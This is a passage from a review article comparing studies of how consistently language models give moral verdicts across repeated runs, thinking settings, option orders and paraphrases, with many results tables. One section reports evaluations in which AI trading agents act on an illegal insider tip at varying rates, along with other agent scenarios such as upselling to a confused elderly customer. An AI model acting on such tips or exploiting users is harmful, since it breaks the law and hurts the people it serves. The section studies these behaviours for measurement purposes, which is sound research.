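| Model, dilemma and wording | Disagreement, all replies | Disagreement, clear answers only | Pairs with one "yes" and one "no", all replies |
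|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, trolley, original | 0.72 | 0.48 | 13% |
| o3, trolley, original | 0.22 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-4o, footbridge, original | 0.08 | under 0.01 | under 1% |
| o3-mini, footbridge, original | 0.21 | 0.42 | under 1% |
| o3, footbridge, original | 0.58 | 0.34 | 8% |
| o3-mini, footbridge, described | 0.41 | 0.41 | 41% |
| o3, footbridge, described | 0.65 | 0.47 | 23% |

Leaving out non-engagement can make a model look more or less consistent. It makes o3 look perfectly consistent on the trolley problem, although o3 refused about one request in eight. (Himmelreich writes that no trolley wording triggered refusals from the reasoning-trained models, but his tables show some.) For o3-mini on the original footbridge prompt, leaving out refusals doubles the disagreement, because the model usually refused. The higher figure rests on only 115 of its 1,000 replies. Under either method,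 GPT-4o varies more than o3-mini on the original trolley prompt, and both reasoning-trained models vary more than GPT-4o on the footbridge.

The full count is closest to what users experience, since a refusal is a different answer from a "yes". The share of direct contradictions matters more to someone worried about getting opposite advice. GPT-4o's trolley replies show how misleading it can be to report only one of the two figures.

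Whether a reply counts as refusal or discussion also depends partly on how the terms are defined. Of GPT-4o's 1,000 trolley replies, 436 contained refusal language, but 299 of these went on to discuss the dilemma. Himmelreich's main analysis counts those 299 as discussion, which gives the disagreement of 0.72. His stricter alternative counts them as refusals, which lowers the figure to 0.67. The numbers of "yes" and "no" answers are the same in both analyses.

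Pfeffer and colleagues thought the refusals most likely came from restrictions on violent content and excluded them from one comparison, which raised o1-mini's "yes" rate on the footbridge from 40% to 60%. Their explanation is plausible, but the excluded replies were not all alike. Himmelreich found 28 in which o1-mini treated the footbridge dilemma as a real crisis and referred the user to mental health services. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), a study of bias tests, argues more generally that any test that filters out refusals before scoring will miss differences in how often models refuse.

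A model's refusal rate on one prompt is a poor guide to its behaviour on others. The GPT-4o version that declined so many trolley requests abstained on at most 0.4% of each type of question in *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), which also used yes/no questions and two-option dilemmas. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025), another study of moral dilemmas, found that many apparent refusals were replies in the wrong format, and that small changes to the prompt had a fairly large effect on how often models gave a valid answer.

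Refusals can also be consistent. Huang found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its thinking off, refused all of the more than 12,000 requests about two veterinary dilemmas and none about the other 18. GPT-5.6-Luna, a newer OpenAI model, answered all 20 dilemmas. Refusals add to run-to-run variation only when a model refuses the same dilemma some of the time, as o3 did on both of Himmelreich's dilemmas.

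### The same prompt nine days later

Himmelreich sent GPT-4o the original trolley prompt in both sessions, on 5 and 14 March, with the same model version and settings. The share of "yes" answers fell from 30.3% to 14%, while non-engagement rose from 49% to 69%. If the underlying rate had stayed the same and the requests were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 0.1% of the time.

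The rate hardly moved within the first session. Himmelreich divided the 1,000 requests into four consecutive blocks, and each had a "yes" rate between 30.0% and 30.4%. If the replies were independent, the highest and lowest blocks would normally differ by about six percentage points. The rates are surprisingly even, and he does not explain why.

Only GPT-4o's answers to the trolley dilemma shifted. Its "no" rate on the footbridge was 96% in the first session and 97% in the second, and the other three models' answers changed by no more than about five percentage points on either dilemma. Himmelreich suggests that OpenAI may have changed its safety filters, which operate outside the model, but he cannot rule out other changes to the servers. The original study also used the same version of GPT-4o, and recorded 41.5% "yes" answers and far fewer refusals.

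Two-run disagreement barely reflects this drift. It was 0.72 in the first session and 0.68 in the second, and a reply from one session would differ from a reply from the other 72% of the time. GPT-4o's replies already varied so much within a session that a user who asked on both dates would be no more likely to get different replies than one who asked twice on 5 March. However, a researcher measuring how often the model recommends pulling the lever would get results 16 points apart on the two dates.

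Himmelreich recommends that researchers record the "system fingerprint", a code that OpenAI returns with each reply to identify the server configuration, though he had not done so himself. The code may be less useful than he hopes. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) had language models rank candidate solutions to arithmetic problems and found that the fingerprint did not predict how stable the rankings were. In their main test, agreement between identical requests sent a day apart was only 0.78. In a follow-up, agreement was 0.805 between requests on the same day and 0.800 between requests on different days, so the delay made almost no difference. Researchers therefore need same-day repeats before they can attribute a change to the passage of time.

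Not all newer models drift in this way. Huang asked three models the same moral questions again after gaps of three days to four weeks. With thinking off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer 98.8% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 97.5%. GPT-5.6-Luna, with its reasoning effort set to "none", gave the same answer only 85.6% of the time, but its average stance moved by less than 0.001 on a scale from −1 to 1, so this was ordinary run-to-run variation. GPT-4o's trolley answers showed both run-to-run variation and a change in the overall pattern.

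### How far the result reaches

Two dilemmas and two models of each kind are little evidence for a claim about reasoning training. All four models come from OpenAI, although Himmelreich's wider data set includes 16 models from four providers. The four also differ in size and in other parts of their training, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of reasoning. Their versions date from July 2024 to April 2025, and OpenAI has released several generations since. Himmelreich does not report preregistering the study, which would have meant publicly filing a plan before collecting data, so readers cannot tell which comparisons he chose in advance.

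The dilemmas are among the most famous in philosophy, so a model may repeat a familiar answer to a prompt that names one instead of weighing the case afresh. The prompt also forces a "yes" or "no", so a model can show difficulty with the footbridge case only by varying its answer or breaking the format. When Huang instead let models state a decision in their own words, two other models acting as judges both found a clear commitment in 97.5% of the responses, so researchers can get a verdict without forcing a "yes" or "no".

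Himmelreich also doubts whether trolley answers reveal a commitment to utilitarianism. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) uses a psychological scale that divides utilitarian attitudes into impartial beneficence and instrumental harm. Impartial beneficence is support for the greater good even when it requires personal sacrifice, such as giving away money one does not need. Instrumental harm is a willingness to hurt some people to help more. The footbridge tests only the second, and a person who accepts the push may care little about strangers in general. This doubt weakens the claim that reasoning makes models more utilitarian, but it matters less for consistency. Two users who described the footbridge to o3-mini had a 41% chance of receiving opposite advice, whatever moral theory lay behind the answers.

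## The same model with thinking switched on and off

Himmelreich's comparison cannot separate the effect of reasoning from the effects of other differences between his four models. Switching thinking on and off in a single model leaves its weights (the numbers that training produced) unchanged, so differences in size or training data cannot explain any change in its answers.

This design tests only whether writing a chain of reasoning before an answer makes that answer more or less variable. That is a narrower question than whether reasoning-trained models are less consistent than generalist chat models, because a model with its thinking off is still reasoning-trained. If training on mathematics and code had made a model's moral verdicts less settled, the effect might be present in both settings and so not show up in the comparison.

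The temperature also has to be the same in both modes. Anthropic's interface rejects a temperature of zero while Claude's extended thinking is on. A researcher who used zero with thinking off and the default with thinking on would probably find more variation with thinking on, even if the reasoning had no effect. Madur avoided this by leaving Claude at its default temperature throughout.

### One hundred scenarios, three runs

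Madur wrote 100 scenarios for the experiment. Fifteen are trolley problems and similar cases, 25 cover moral concerns such as loyalty, authority and sanctity, and ten are contemporary dilemmas such as heritable gene editing. The other 50 are variants of 20 base stories, ten of which appear in two wordings and ten in three versions that change details such as a person's age or occupation. Five models answered every scenario three times in each mode, and 2,963 of the 3,000 requests produced a usable reply.

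In each of the ten combinations of model and mode, the yes/no verdict changed between the three runs on 0 to 7 of the 100 scenarios. The ethical framework that the model named as its basis, such as utilitarian or deontological, changed on 4 to 22. Madur does not report which figures come from runs with thinking on, so the paper does not show whether thinking raised or lowered run-to-run variation. Madur has released every response, however, so anyone could calculate the figures for each mode.

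Verdicts varied little in both modes. With seven split scenarios in 100, two runs disagreed on under 5% of scenarios on average, because a two-to-one split among three runs means that two of the three possible pairs differ. Himmelreich found 41% disagreement for o3-mini on the fully described footbridge. Part of the gap comes from the choice of scenarios, since all five models gave the same majority verdict on 79 of the 100 with thinking off. Temperature also contributes, because Madur ran Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen at zero, which removes most of the randomness, and only Claude and GPT-5.5 at their defaults.

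Three runs also miss a good deal of instability. A model that gives its usual verdict 90% of the time will give it in all three runs 73% of the time. Madur chose three because it is the smallest number that allows a majority vote, and estimates that a ten-run version would cost about $100, compared with $30 for the original.

### Changes between the two modes

Madur took the majority verdict of the three runs in each mode and counted how often the two majorities differed. The table also shows how many of the ten reworded pairs received the same verdict in both wordings, and how many of the ten demographic sets received mixed verdicts.

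| Model | Verdict changed | Framework changed | Reworded pairs that agreed, off → on | Demographic sets with mixed verdicts, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 9% | 10 → 9 | 1 → 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6% | 11% | 9 → 9 | 2 → 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1% | 10% | 9 → 9 | 1 → 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8% | 19% | 10 → 9 | 3 → 1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 9% | 15% | 10 → 10 | 2 → 1 |

Some verdicts would have changed even in the same mode, because two sets of three runs can have different majorities by chance. The number of split scenarios gives a rough limit on these chance changes. If the underlying probabilities stay the same, the expected number of changed majorities is at most two-thirds of the expected number of split scenarios. With seven split scenarios, that is just under five changes in 100. Thinking therefore probably did alter some verdicts for DeepSeek and Qwen, but the single changes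 for Claude and Gemini could easily be due to chance. It is unclear whether thinking altered any verdicts for GPT-5.5, which had six changes.

The amount of reasoning does not fully explain how many verdicts each model changed. Qwen and DeepSeek wrote the most reasoning and changed the most verdicts, but Gemini averaged 532 reasoning tokens per call and changed one verdict, while GPT-5.5 averaged 84 and changed six. The models also differ in many other ways, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of reasoning length.

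Frameworks changed more often than verdicts in all five models, and Madur concludes that reasoning changes the stated justification more often than the verdict. That may be right, but framework labels also varied more than verdicts when the thinking setting stayed the same, so noise could account for much of the difference. A model can also name a framework that doesn't match its reasoning. Madur counted words associated with each framework, such as "duty" and "greatest good", in the visible reasoning and checked whether the framework whose words appeared most often matched the label. The two matched at least 90% of the time for DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen, 58% for GPT-5.5 and 24% for Claude. The Claude figure comes from only 25 pieces of reasoning, since the others contained none of the listed words.

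Thinking hardly affected consistency across wordings. The five models gave the same verdict on both wordings in 48 of 50 pairs with thinking off and 46 with it on. The demographic results changed more. The models gave mixed verdicts on nine of 50 demographic sets with thinking off and five with it on. DeepSeek accounted for half of that drop, as the proportion of its sets with mixed verdicts fell from 0.30 to 0.10.

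Giving fewer mixed verdicts is not always an improvement. In one set, a parent steals food from a supermarket. With thinking off, DeepSeek excused an unemployed parent whose children had not eaten for two days and a working-class parent whose pay was late, but condemned a middle-class professional who simply did not pay. The three parents differ in how badly they need the food, and many people would judge them differently too. Madur's measure counts the mixed verdicts as demographic inconsistency, but they could equally be justified sensitivity to the scenario.

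Other research reports that reasoning shifts verdicts. *Assessing Behavioral Effects of Reasoning (or the lack of) in LLMs* (NeurIPS 2025 workshop) found that models without reasoning stayed closer to human intuitions, while models with it tended to favour consequentialist or rule-based choices. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) tested 14 models, some with reasoning and some without, on 27 trolley-style dilemmas, and reports that explicit reasoning often increased both "moral decisiveness and ethical divergence". A shift in verdicts doesn't imply a change in run-to-run variation, though, since a model could answer "no" on every run without thinking and "yes" on every run with it.

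### Agreement between the five models

Madur's main result measures agreement between different models, not between runs of the same model. Over all 100 scenarios, Krippendorff's alpha for the majority verdicts was 0.78 with thinking off and 0.79 with it on. With thinking off, at least one model's verdict differed from the others' on 21 scenarios, including the footbridge, flag desecration, consensual cannibalism and a race to develop AI. On these 21, alpha rose from 0.08 to 0.23 with thinking on, but the 95% interval for the change (−0.05 to 0.36) includes zero.

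A second test looks more favourable. Of the ten possible pairs among the five models, the average number that agreed on a disputed scenario rose from 5.4 to 6.7 (p = 0.026). Agreement improved on ten scenarios, worsened on four and stayed the same on seven. However, Madur made about 20 comparisons and notes that this result would not remain significant after correcting for that number.

The way Madur selected the scenarios also makes an increase in agreement more likely. The 21 disputed scenarios are those on which the models disagreed when thinking was off. If Madur had repeated the thinking-off runs, a few close verdicts would probably have gone the other way, and average agreement on those scenarios would have tended to rise. The remaining 79 started with perfect agreement, so agreement on them could not rise, and it fell on four. Over all 100 scenarios, the average number of agreeing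 pairs rose only from about 9.0 to 9.1 out of ten. Any convergence between the models was therefore small, and convergence would not show that each model had become more consistent.

### Ratings at several levels of effort

Huang's study of yes–no bias repeats each question more often and in many more forms. Huang tested eight of its ten models, five from Claude and three from OpenAI, at two or more thinking settings. The answers were collected in July and August 2026, always at a temperature of 1, so temperature does not differ between settings.

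Each dilemma has two courses of action. One follows cost–benefit reasoning, such as sacrificing one person to save more, and the other follows a moral rule. The model rated each course in separate conversations. The question asked whether the act was acceptable, whether it was right, or whether someone should do it. The scale ran to 10 or to 100, and a high number meant approval in half the forms and disapproval in the other half. These variations give 12 forms of the question for each course. Most models answered each form five times, which makes 2,160 ratings per setting over the 18 dilemmas in the main analysis.

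The model's stance on a dilemma is its rating of the cost–benefit course minus its rating of the rule-following course, with both ratings rescaled from 0 to 1. A stance of 1 is complete support for the cost–benefit course, and −1 is complete support for the rule-following course. Cross-form incoherence is the standard deviation of the stance over the 12 forms of the question, after subtracting the part due to run-to-run noise. An incoherence of 0.2 means the gap between the two ratings typically shifts by about two points on a ten-point scale when the form changes.

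Generalizability is the share of variance that comes from the dilemmas, calculated here as the variance between dilemmas divided by the sum of that variance and the variance between forms. The values below are estimates from Huang's published figures for each dilemma, and the lowest and highest, 0.79 and 0.97, match the range that Huang reports. The last column shows the bias toward answering "yes" on separate yes/no questions, where −1 means that the model always answers "no".

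| Model | Thinking setting | Cross-form incoherence | Generalizability (estimated) | Bias toward "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | off | 0.196 | 0.84 | −0.74 |
| | 8,000-token budget | 0.106 | 0.91 | −0.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | off | 0.139 | 0.90 | −0.91 |
| | 8,000-token budget | 0.100 | 0.94 | −0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | off | 0.143 | 0.88 | −0.27 |
| | low | 0.143 | 0.88 | −0.29 |
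| | 8,000-token budget | 0.139 | 0.89 | −0.21 |
| | maximum | 0.118 | 0.91 | −0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | off | 0.170 | 0.85 | 0.07 |
| | low | 0.180 | 0.82 | 0.12 |
| Claude Opus 5 | off | 0.113 | 0.94 | −0.32 |
| | maximum | 0.100 | 0.95 | −0.04 |
| GPT-5.5 | none | 0.153 | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| | low | 0.117 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| | high | 0.104 | 0.97 | −0.04 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | none | 0.211 | 0.79 | 0.01 |
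| | low | 0.211 | 0.82 | 0.19 |
| | high | 0.171 | 0.88 | 0.11 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | none | 0.153 | 0.87 | −0.08 |
| | low | 0.128 | 0.92 | −0.07 |
| | high | 0.122 | 0.93 | −0.09 |

Seven of the eight models had lower incoherence and higher generalizability at their highest thinking setting than with thinking off, so their ratings depended less on how Huang asked the question. Incoherence fell by between 12% (Opus 5) and 46% (Haiku 4.5). Only Haiku's two 95% intervals do not overlap, so the evidence for any other single model is weaker.

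Sonnet 5 is the exception, but at its low setting it wrote no reasoning on 99.1% of calls, so its two rows are close to a comparison of the model with itself. The 0.01 difference in incoherence between them gives a rough idea of how much the measure can move when almost nothing has changed.

Sonnet 4.6 shows the same pattern across four settings. Its median number of reasoning tokens was 0 with thinking off, 0 at low effort, 7 with the 8,000-token budget and 656 at maximum effort. Its incoherence stayed between 0.139 and 0.143 at the first three settings and fell to 0.118 at maximum effort. A study that compared only "off" with "low" would have found no effect of thinking, even though the model had hardly done any. The same doubt applies to Madur's finding that Claude changed one verdict, because Claude averaged only 33 reasoning tokens.

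### Run-to-run noise at each setting

Huang removes run-to-run noise before calculating incoherence, so the fall in incoherence does not mean that repeated answers to one question became more alike. Huang reports that noise separately, as a share of the variance between forms. With thinking off, the share was between 0.8% and 4.5% for the Claude models. Across the whole panel, the lowest share was 0.7% for Sonnet 5 and the highest was 27.9% for GPT-5.6-Luna, both at low effort.

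If the shares describe averages over five repeats, as they appear to, a single estimate of Luna's stance at low effort had an SD of roughly 0.18 from noise alone, compared with about 0.03 for Sonnet 5. The choice of model can therefore matter a great deal to run-to-run variation, even at the same requested level of thinking.

Luna's share of noise was higher at low effort than at either "none" or "high", possibly because Luna wrote no reasoning on 60.5% of its low-effort calls. Repeats of the same question therefore mixed answers given with and without reasoning, and the two kinds could differ. On one version of a dilemma about medicine, for example, Luna's average stance was −0.02 at "none" and 0.51 at "high".

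Huang found that dilemmas on which noise made up at least half the variance between forms were concentrated in certain configurations, including Haiku 4.5 with thinking on. This doesn't show that thinking increased the noise, because the share of noise can rise while the amount stays the same. Suppose noise made up 4.5% of Haiku's variance with thinking off, the top of the Claude range. With thinking on, Haiku's incoherence fell from 0.196 to 0.106, so the variance between forms shrank by about 70%. The same amount of noise would then make up roughly 14% of the total.

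So Huang's figures support the claim that thinking makes ratings more coherent across forms, but not a general claim that it makes them more or less repeatable. The study has over a million answers because it uses so many forms, but no form of a rating question has more than five identical-prompt repeats in any setting. These repeats are enough to estimate average noise over hundreds of questions, but too few to show how often a particular verdict would change.

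### Consistent answers to a biased question

With thinking off, Sonnet 4.5 almost always repeated its answers, but it answered "no" almost every time, whether Huang asked if it approved of an act or opposed it (a bias of −0.91). With an 8,000-token thinking budget, the bias shrank to −0.22. Huang could read only 81% of the replies with thinking off as a clear "yes" or "no", so the exact size of the change is uncertain, but the missing replies alone are unlikely to explain a difference this large.

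Thinking also reduced the bias in Haiku 4.5 and Opus 5, but not in GPT-5.4-mini, which had almost no bias at "none", a bias of 0.19 at "low" and 0.11 at "high". Between "none" and "high", its ratings became more coherent but its yes/no answers became more biased, so a researcher could reach opposite conclusions about this model from the two formats.

Luna's total bias stayed close to −0.08 at all three settings, but its preference for the affirmative side weakened with more thinking. Huang also asked the questions with "A" and "B" standing for "yes" and "no", and varied which letter meant which. Luna still tended to approve when asked whether it approved and to oppose when asked whether it opposed. This preference fell from 0.42 at "none" to 0.32 at "low" and 0.22 at "high". Its size depends on the exact wording, however. When Huang rewrote the whole question instead of swapping "approve"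 for "oppose", the preference at "none" was only 0.13, and the interval included zero.

With thinking on, Haiku's bias from the words "yes" and "no" affected fewer dilemmas but stayed about as strong on the hardest ones, where the two sides are evenly balanced. Huang's curve for a model's verdicts includes the size of the bias and s, which describes how gradually the verdicts change. Thinking reduced the size of Haiku's bias by 59% and s by about the same proportion. On an evenly balanced dilemma, the curve without thinking gives a 25% chance of supporting the cost–benefit course when support requires a "yes" and 75% when it requires a "no". With thinking on, the figures are 23% and 77%.

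### Sharper verdicts and shifted stances

A lower s generally makes verdicts more stable, because the probability of the usual verdict rises faster as the stance moves away from zero. Huang measured s in two smaller models with public weights, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano. Switching on thinking lowered s from 0.27 to 0.15 in Qwen and from 0.30 to 0.13 in Nemotron.

For a dilemma on which Qwen has a stance of 0.3, the curve without its bias term implies that two verdicts differ 37% of the time with thinking off and 20% with it on. For a closer dilemma, with a stance of 0.1, the figures are 48% and 44%. Thinking would therefore reduce variation least on the dilemmas where a model's verdicts vary most. The fit pools several forms of each question, so these percentages include variation from changes of wording as well as from repeated runs.

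Thinking affected the same two models differently on the rating scales. Qwen's incoherence fell from 0.40 to 0.18 with thinking, and its generalizability rose from 0.42 to 0.86. Nemotron's incoherence stayed about the same and its yes/no bias grew, although its ranking of the dilemmas moved much closer to that of the other models. With thinking off, Nemotron had given all the dilemmas similar ratings, which partly explains its moderate incoherence.

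Thinking also changed the stances themselves, and the change differed between the two main model families. The average distance of a stance from zero rose in all three OpenAI models, from 0.46 to 0.59 in GPT-5.5, from 0.41 to 0.57 in GPT-5.4-mini and from 0.35 to 0.43 in Luna. It fell from 0.44 to 0.32 in Haiku 4.5, and stayed the same or fell slightly in Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 5. If nothing else changed, the OpenAI models would have fewer close cases with thinking on and Haiku would have more.

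Leaving out Sonnet 5, the stance changed sign between the lowest and highest effort settings in 12 of the 126 combinations of model and dilemma, and in ten of those it moved by more than 0.2. The rate of about 10% is close to the 8% and 9% that Madur found for DeepSeek and Qwen. Most of the changes came from three models, with four in Luna and three each in Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini. Haiku and Opus 5 had none. GPT-5.4-mini's stance on the two versions of the medicine dilemma went from about −0.3 to 0.66 and 0.67. A user who switched between those settings would get the opposite recommendation, even if the model answered consistently at each one.

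### What else changes with the switch

Two settings can differ in more than the reasoning phase, even when the model's weights are the same. When Huang gave Claude a manual thinking budget, the provider's count of input tokens rose by exactly 29 on every prompt compared, although the prompt text had not changed. Anthropic's servers apparently add text or markers to the request when a budget is set.

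Refusals also changed. Sonnet 4.6 refused at least 471 of 480 rating requests about two veterinary dilemmas with thinking off, and refused about as often at low effort. With the 8,000-token budget, it refused none, although its median reasoning was only seven tokens. That is very little reasoning to produce such a large change, and Huang suggests that the extra input might be responsible. Researchers who compared only thinking off with the 8,000-token budget, and counted refusals as answers, could attribute to reasoning an effect that came from how the provider handles requests.

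The behaviour of a setting can also change over time. In June 2026, Sonnet 4.6 at low effort produced some thinking on 59% of Huang's test requests. By August, it produced none on the matching requests, under the same model name. Anthropic says it does not update the weights behind an existing name, but other parts of its service can change. Huang collected Sonnet 4.6's maximum-effort answers about two weeks after those for its other settings, so the change in its results at maximum effort could reflect the later date as well as the reasoning. To rule this out, a researcher would need to alternate requests with thinking on and off within the same session and record how many reasoning tokens each one used.

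## Changes of order and wording compared with run-to-run noise

Huang found that thinking made most models' ratings depend less on the form of the question. Answers can also depend on morally irrelevant details, such as which option comes first or what a fictional company is called. Whether repeating a question is enough to check an answer depends on how much these details matter compared with run-to-run noise.

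### Rankings built from pairs

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, studied the effect of option order without sampling noise. They showed five models pairs of one-sentence descriptions of bad behaviour and asked which was morally worse, "1" or "2". Like Costa and colleagues, they read token probabilities directly instead of collecting repeated answers, so they had to run every model in a non-reasoning setting.

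Each item describes a violation of one of seven moral principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty or sanctity. The items form six groups of seven, ranked from most to least severe, and each group gives 21 pairs. Each model saw every pair in both orders, which gave 12 choice sets per model and 60 in total.

The researchers wanted to know whether each set of choices could have come from a ranking of the seven violations. This requires the choices to be transitive, meaning that if a model judges A worse than B and B worse than C, it must also judge A worse than C. Suppose a model judges deliberately running over a squirrel worse than cheating at cards, and cheating at cards worse than breaking a curfew. If it then judges breaking the curfew worse than running over the squirrel, its choices form a cycle and no ranking fits them.

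Because each choice is a probability, there also has to be a rule for how strongly a model must favour one option. Wasson and colleagues tested three:

- The weak utility model requires one ranking that the model follows at least half the time on every pair.
- The high certainty model requires one ranking that it follows at least 90% of the time on every pair.
- The general random utility model allows several rankings, with each choice coming from one drawn at random.

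A set of choices can pass the first test and fail the third. Suppose a model always picks A over B and B over C, but picks A over C only half the time. These choices pass the first test with the ranking A, B, C. They fail the third because, if the model were drawing from several rankings, every one of them would have to put A above B and B above C, so the model would always pick A over C.

| Model | Sets that fit one ranking (of 12) | Sets that fit one ranking at 90% (of 12) | Sets that fit a mixture of rankings (of 12) | Groups with the same result in both orders (of 6) |
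|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All models | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 | 4 of 30 |

The models were far from choosing at random, since only 0.24% of all possible patterns of choice among seven options are transitive. But few of their rankings were firm. Each of the 28 sets that passed the weak test but failed the 90% test had at least one pair for which two answers sampled at a temperature of 1 would differ more than 18% of the time.

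### Reversing the order

Swapping the two descriptions in each pair changed the ranking, or the cycles that prevented a ranking, in 26 of the 30 groups. This count includes small changes, such as in GPT-5.2's most severe group, where only authority and sanctity changed places.

Other changes were much larger. In one order, Grok ranked running over the squirrel as the worst act in the fourth group and a morgue employee eating pizza off a dead body as the second worst. In the other order, these two came last, and the worst act was a man cancelling a blind date as soon as he saw the woman. Llama 4 reversed its judgement on 20 of the 21 pairs in the fifth group, which gives a Kendall's τ of −0.90 between the two orders. On those 20 pairs, Llama favoured the same numbered label both times, so its choice followed the label rather than the act.

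Both of Llama's rankings of that group were transitive, which shows a limit of the test. If every pair listed the principles in the same order, a model that always answered "1" would produce a transitive ranking, and switching the order would exactly reverse it. Wasson and colleagues accept that transitive choices can come from a process with no moral content. They also note that order affects human moral judgements, and that nobody has settled whether it affects language models more.

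Researchers at Saarland University gave chatbots dilemmas that a self-driving car might face. Even changing an option's label from "Case 1" to "(A)" could lead to different choices, according to Scimex's *Chatbots make inconsistent moral judgements*. The researchers recommend varying the prompt and balancing the order of the options before drawing conclusions about a model's values.

### A ranking that appears only in the average

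Researchers often average a model's answers over many questions before describing its values. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 choice sets, the averages for four of the five models fitted both a single ranking and a mixture of rankings. All four put violations of physical care first and violations of loyalty last, as most people did in an earlier study. Gemini's average fitted a mixture of rankings, although none of its 12 individual sets did.

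An invented example shows how averaging can do this. The numbers are the probabilities that a model judges the first act worse than the second:

| | A worse than B | B worse than C | A worse than C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.40 | Cycle: A over B, B over C, C over A |
| Set 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.90 | Cycle: A over C, C over B, B over A |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | Ranking: A, B, C |

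Neither set fits a ranking, but their average does. Wasson and colleagues call this an aggregation artifact. If every set fits a mixture of rankings, their average must fit one too, but the average can also fit a mixture when the individual sets don't. With a single ranking, averaging can create a fit or destroy one.

GPT-5.2's average ranking is identical to its ranking of the fourth group, in both orders. The paper's statement that the average rankings matched none of the individual sets is true of Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, but not of GPT-5.2. The average therefore best described actual choices for GPT-5.2, which was also the most consistent model.

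Averaging over both orders cancels a preference for the first or second position and may reveal a weak moral leaning. But a user sees the options in only one order, so the average may be a poor guide to the answer they get. The four models may agree in putting loyalty last simply because they respond to severity. In a separate survey, people had rated the loyalty violation as the least wrong in every group.

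### Repeated batches and a change of temperature

Wasson and colleagues used probabilities rather than samples, so their results don't show how large order effects are compared with run-to-run variation. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, ran the same prompts hundreds of times. One experiment used a published scenario in which a model acts as a trading agent for a struggling company and receives an illegal tip about a merger. They counted how often each of seven models traded on the tip.

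Over six batches of 300 runs at a fixed temperature, a model's rate of insider trading varied by 3 to 10 percentage points. Chance alone could explain this. If the true rate is 50%, the highest and lowest of six such batches typically differ by about seven points.

Temperature had a much larger effect on some models. DeepSeek V3.1 traded on the tip in 5.3% of runs at a temperature of zero and 53.3% at 0.6. Qwen3 235B went from 1.7% to about 30%. Mistral Small stayed between 59% and 76% at every temperature, while GPT-5, GPT-OSS 120B and Claude 4 Sonnet refused at all of them. Even at temperature zero, about 16 of DeepSeek's 300 runs ended differently from the rest.

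Single decisions can be unpredictable even when the rate is steady. If DeepSeek's rate at 0.6 were close to 53% in every batch, two runs would still make opposite decisions about half the time.

### One company name against another

Libert and colleagues then changed details of the scenario that should not affect the decision, such as the names of the company, the manager and the software tools, the formatting, and the wording of the messages. They kept the temperature at 0.7 and ran each version 300 times. Llama 3.3's rate of insider trading ranged from 0% to 88.7% across versions. The ranges for Mistral Small and DeepSeek were about 71 points, and Qwen's was 49. Rewording had the strongest effect, although some reworded versions also changed minor numbers, such as the size of a stock's loss.

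For Llama, the company's name alone made a large difference:

| Company name | Runs with insider trading | Two-run disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix Asset Management | 88.3% | 0.21 |
| WhiteStone Inc | 77.3% | 0.35 |
| Granite Capital | 53.0% | 0.50 |
| Meridian Partners | 43.0% | 0.49 |

The rates differ by up to 45 points, far more than they do between repeated batches. Libert and colleagues also mention a rate of 0% under some company names, which would widen the range.

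Based on the rates, two runs with the same company name would end in opposite decisions 39% of the time on average, compared with 47% for two runs with different names. The name accounts for about 15% of the variance in single decisions, and run-to-run variation accounts for the rest. In averages over 300 runs, most of the run-to-run variation cancels out, and the name accounts for about 98% of the variance.

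Both descriptions of Llama are correct. For a researcher estimating how often it breaks the law, the choice of company name matters far more than run-to-run noise. But if someone deploys it as a trading agent and lets it decide once, the outcome depends mostly on chance, whatever the company is called.

### Rewritten scenarios

The main experiment in the same paper used three new scenarios, which the models could not have seen in training. In the first, an agent monitoring an industrial site decides whether to stop a chemical leak without legal approval. In the second, a support agent decides whether to recommend an expensive plan to a confused elderly customer. In the third, an agent for a financial company decides whether to answer a question about data policy or only link to a web page. Libert and colleagues wrote five paraphrases of each scenario at each of five stakes levels, and ran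 nine models 100 times on every version.

The table shows each model's largest gap between two paraphrases at the same level of stakes:

| Model | Largest gap between paraphrases (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99 |
| GPT-5.4 | 97 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 88 |
| GLM 5.1 | 86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 75 |
| Llama 3.3 | 73 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 55 |
| Mistral Large | 46 |

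Each of these is the largest of 15 gaps, so typical gaps are smaller. These largest gaps are still well beyond chance, since five batches of 100 runs with the same true rate of 50% would usually differ by about 12 points.

Repeated runs of one prompt can miss a model's sensitivity to wording, as Claude's result shows. Its rates under the two paraphrases were 99 points apart, so one must be at least 99% and the other at most 1%. Two runs of either paraphrase would therefore disagree no more than 2% of the time. A researcher who tested only one paraphrase would conclude that Claude had a settled view, but which view would depend on the paraphrase tested.

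Llama behaved differently in the data-policy scenario. Six of the nine models, including Llama, scored below 0.20 there on what Libert and colleagues call decisiveness:

D = 1 − 4 × (average of p̄(1 − p̄))

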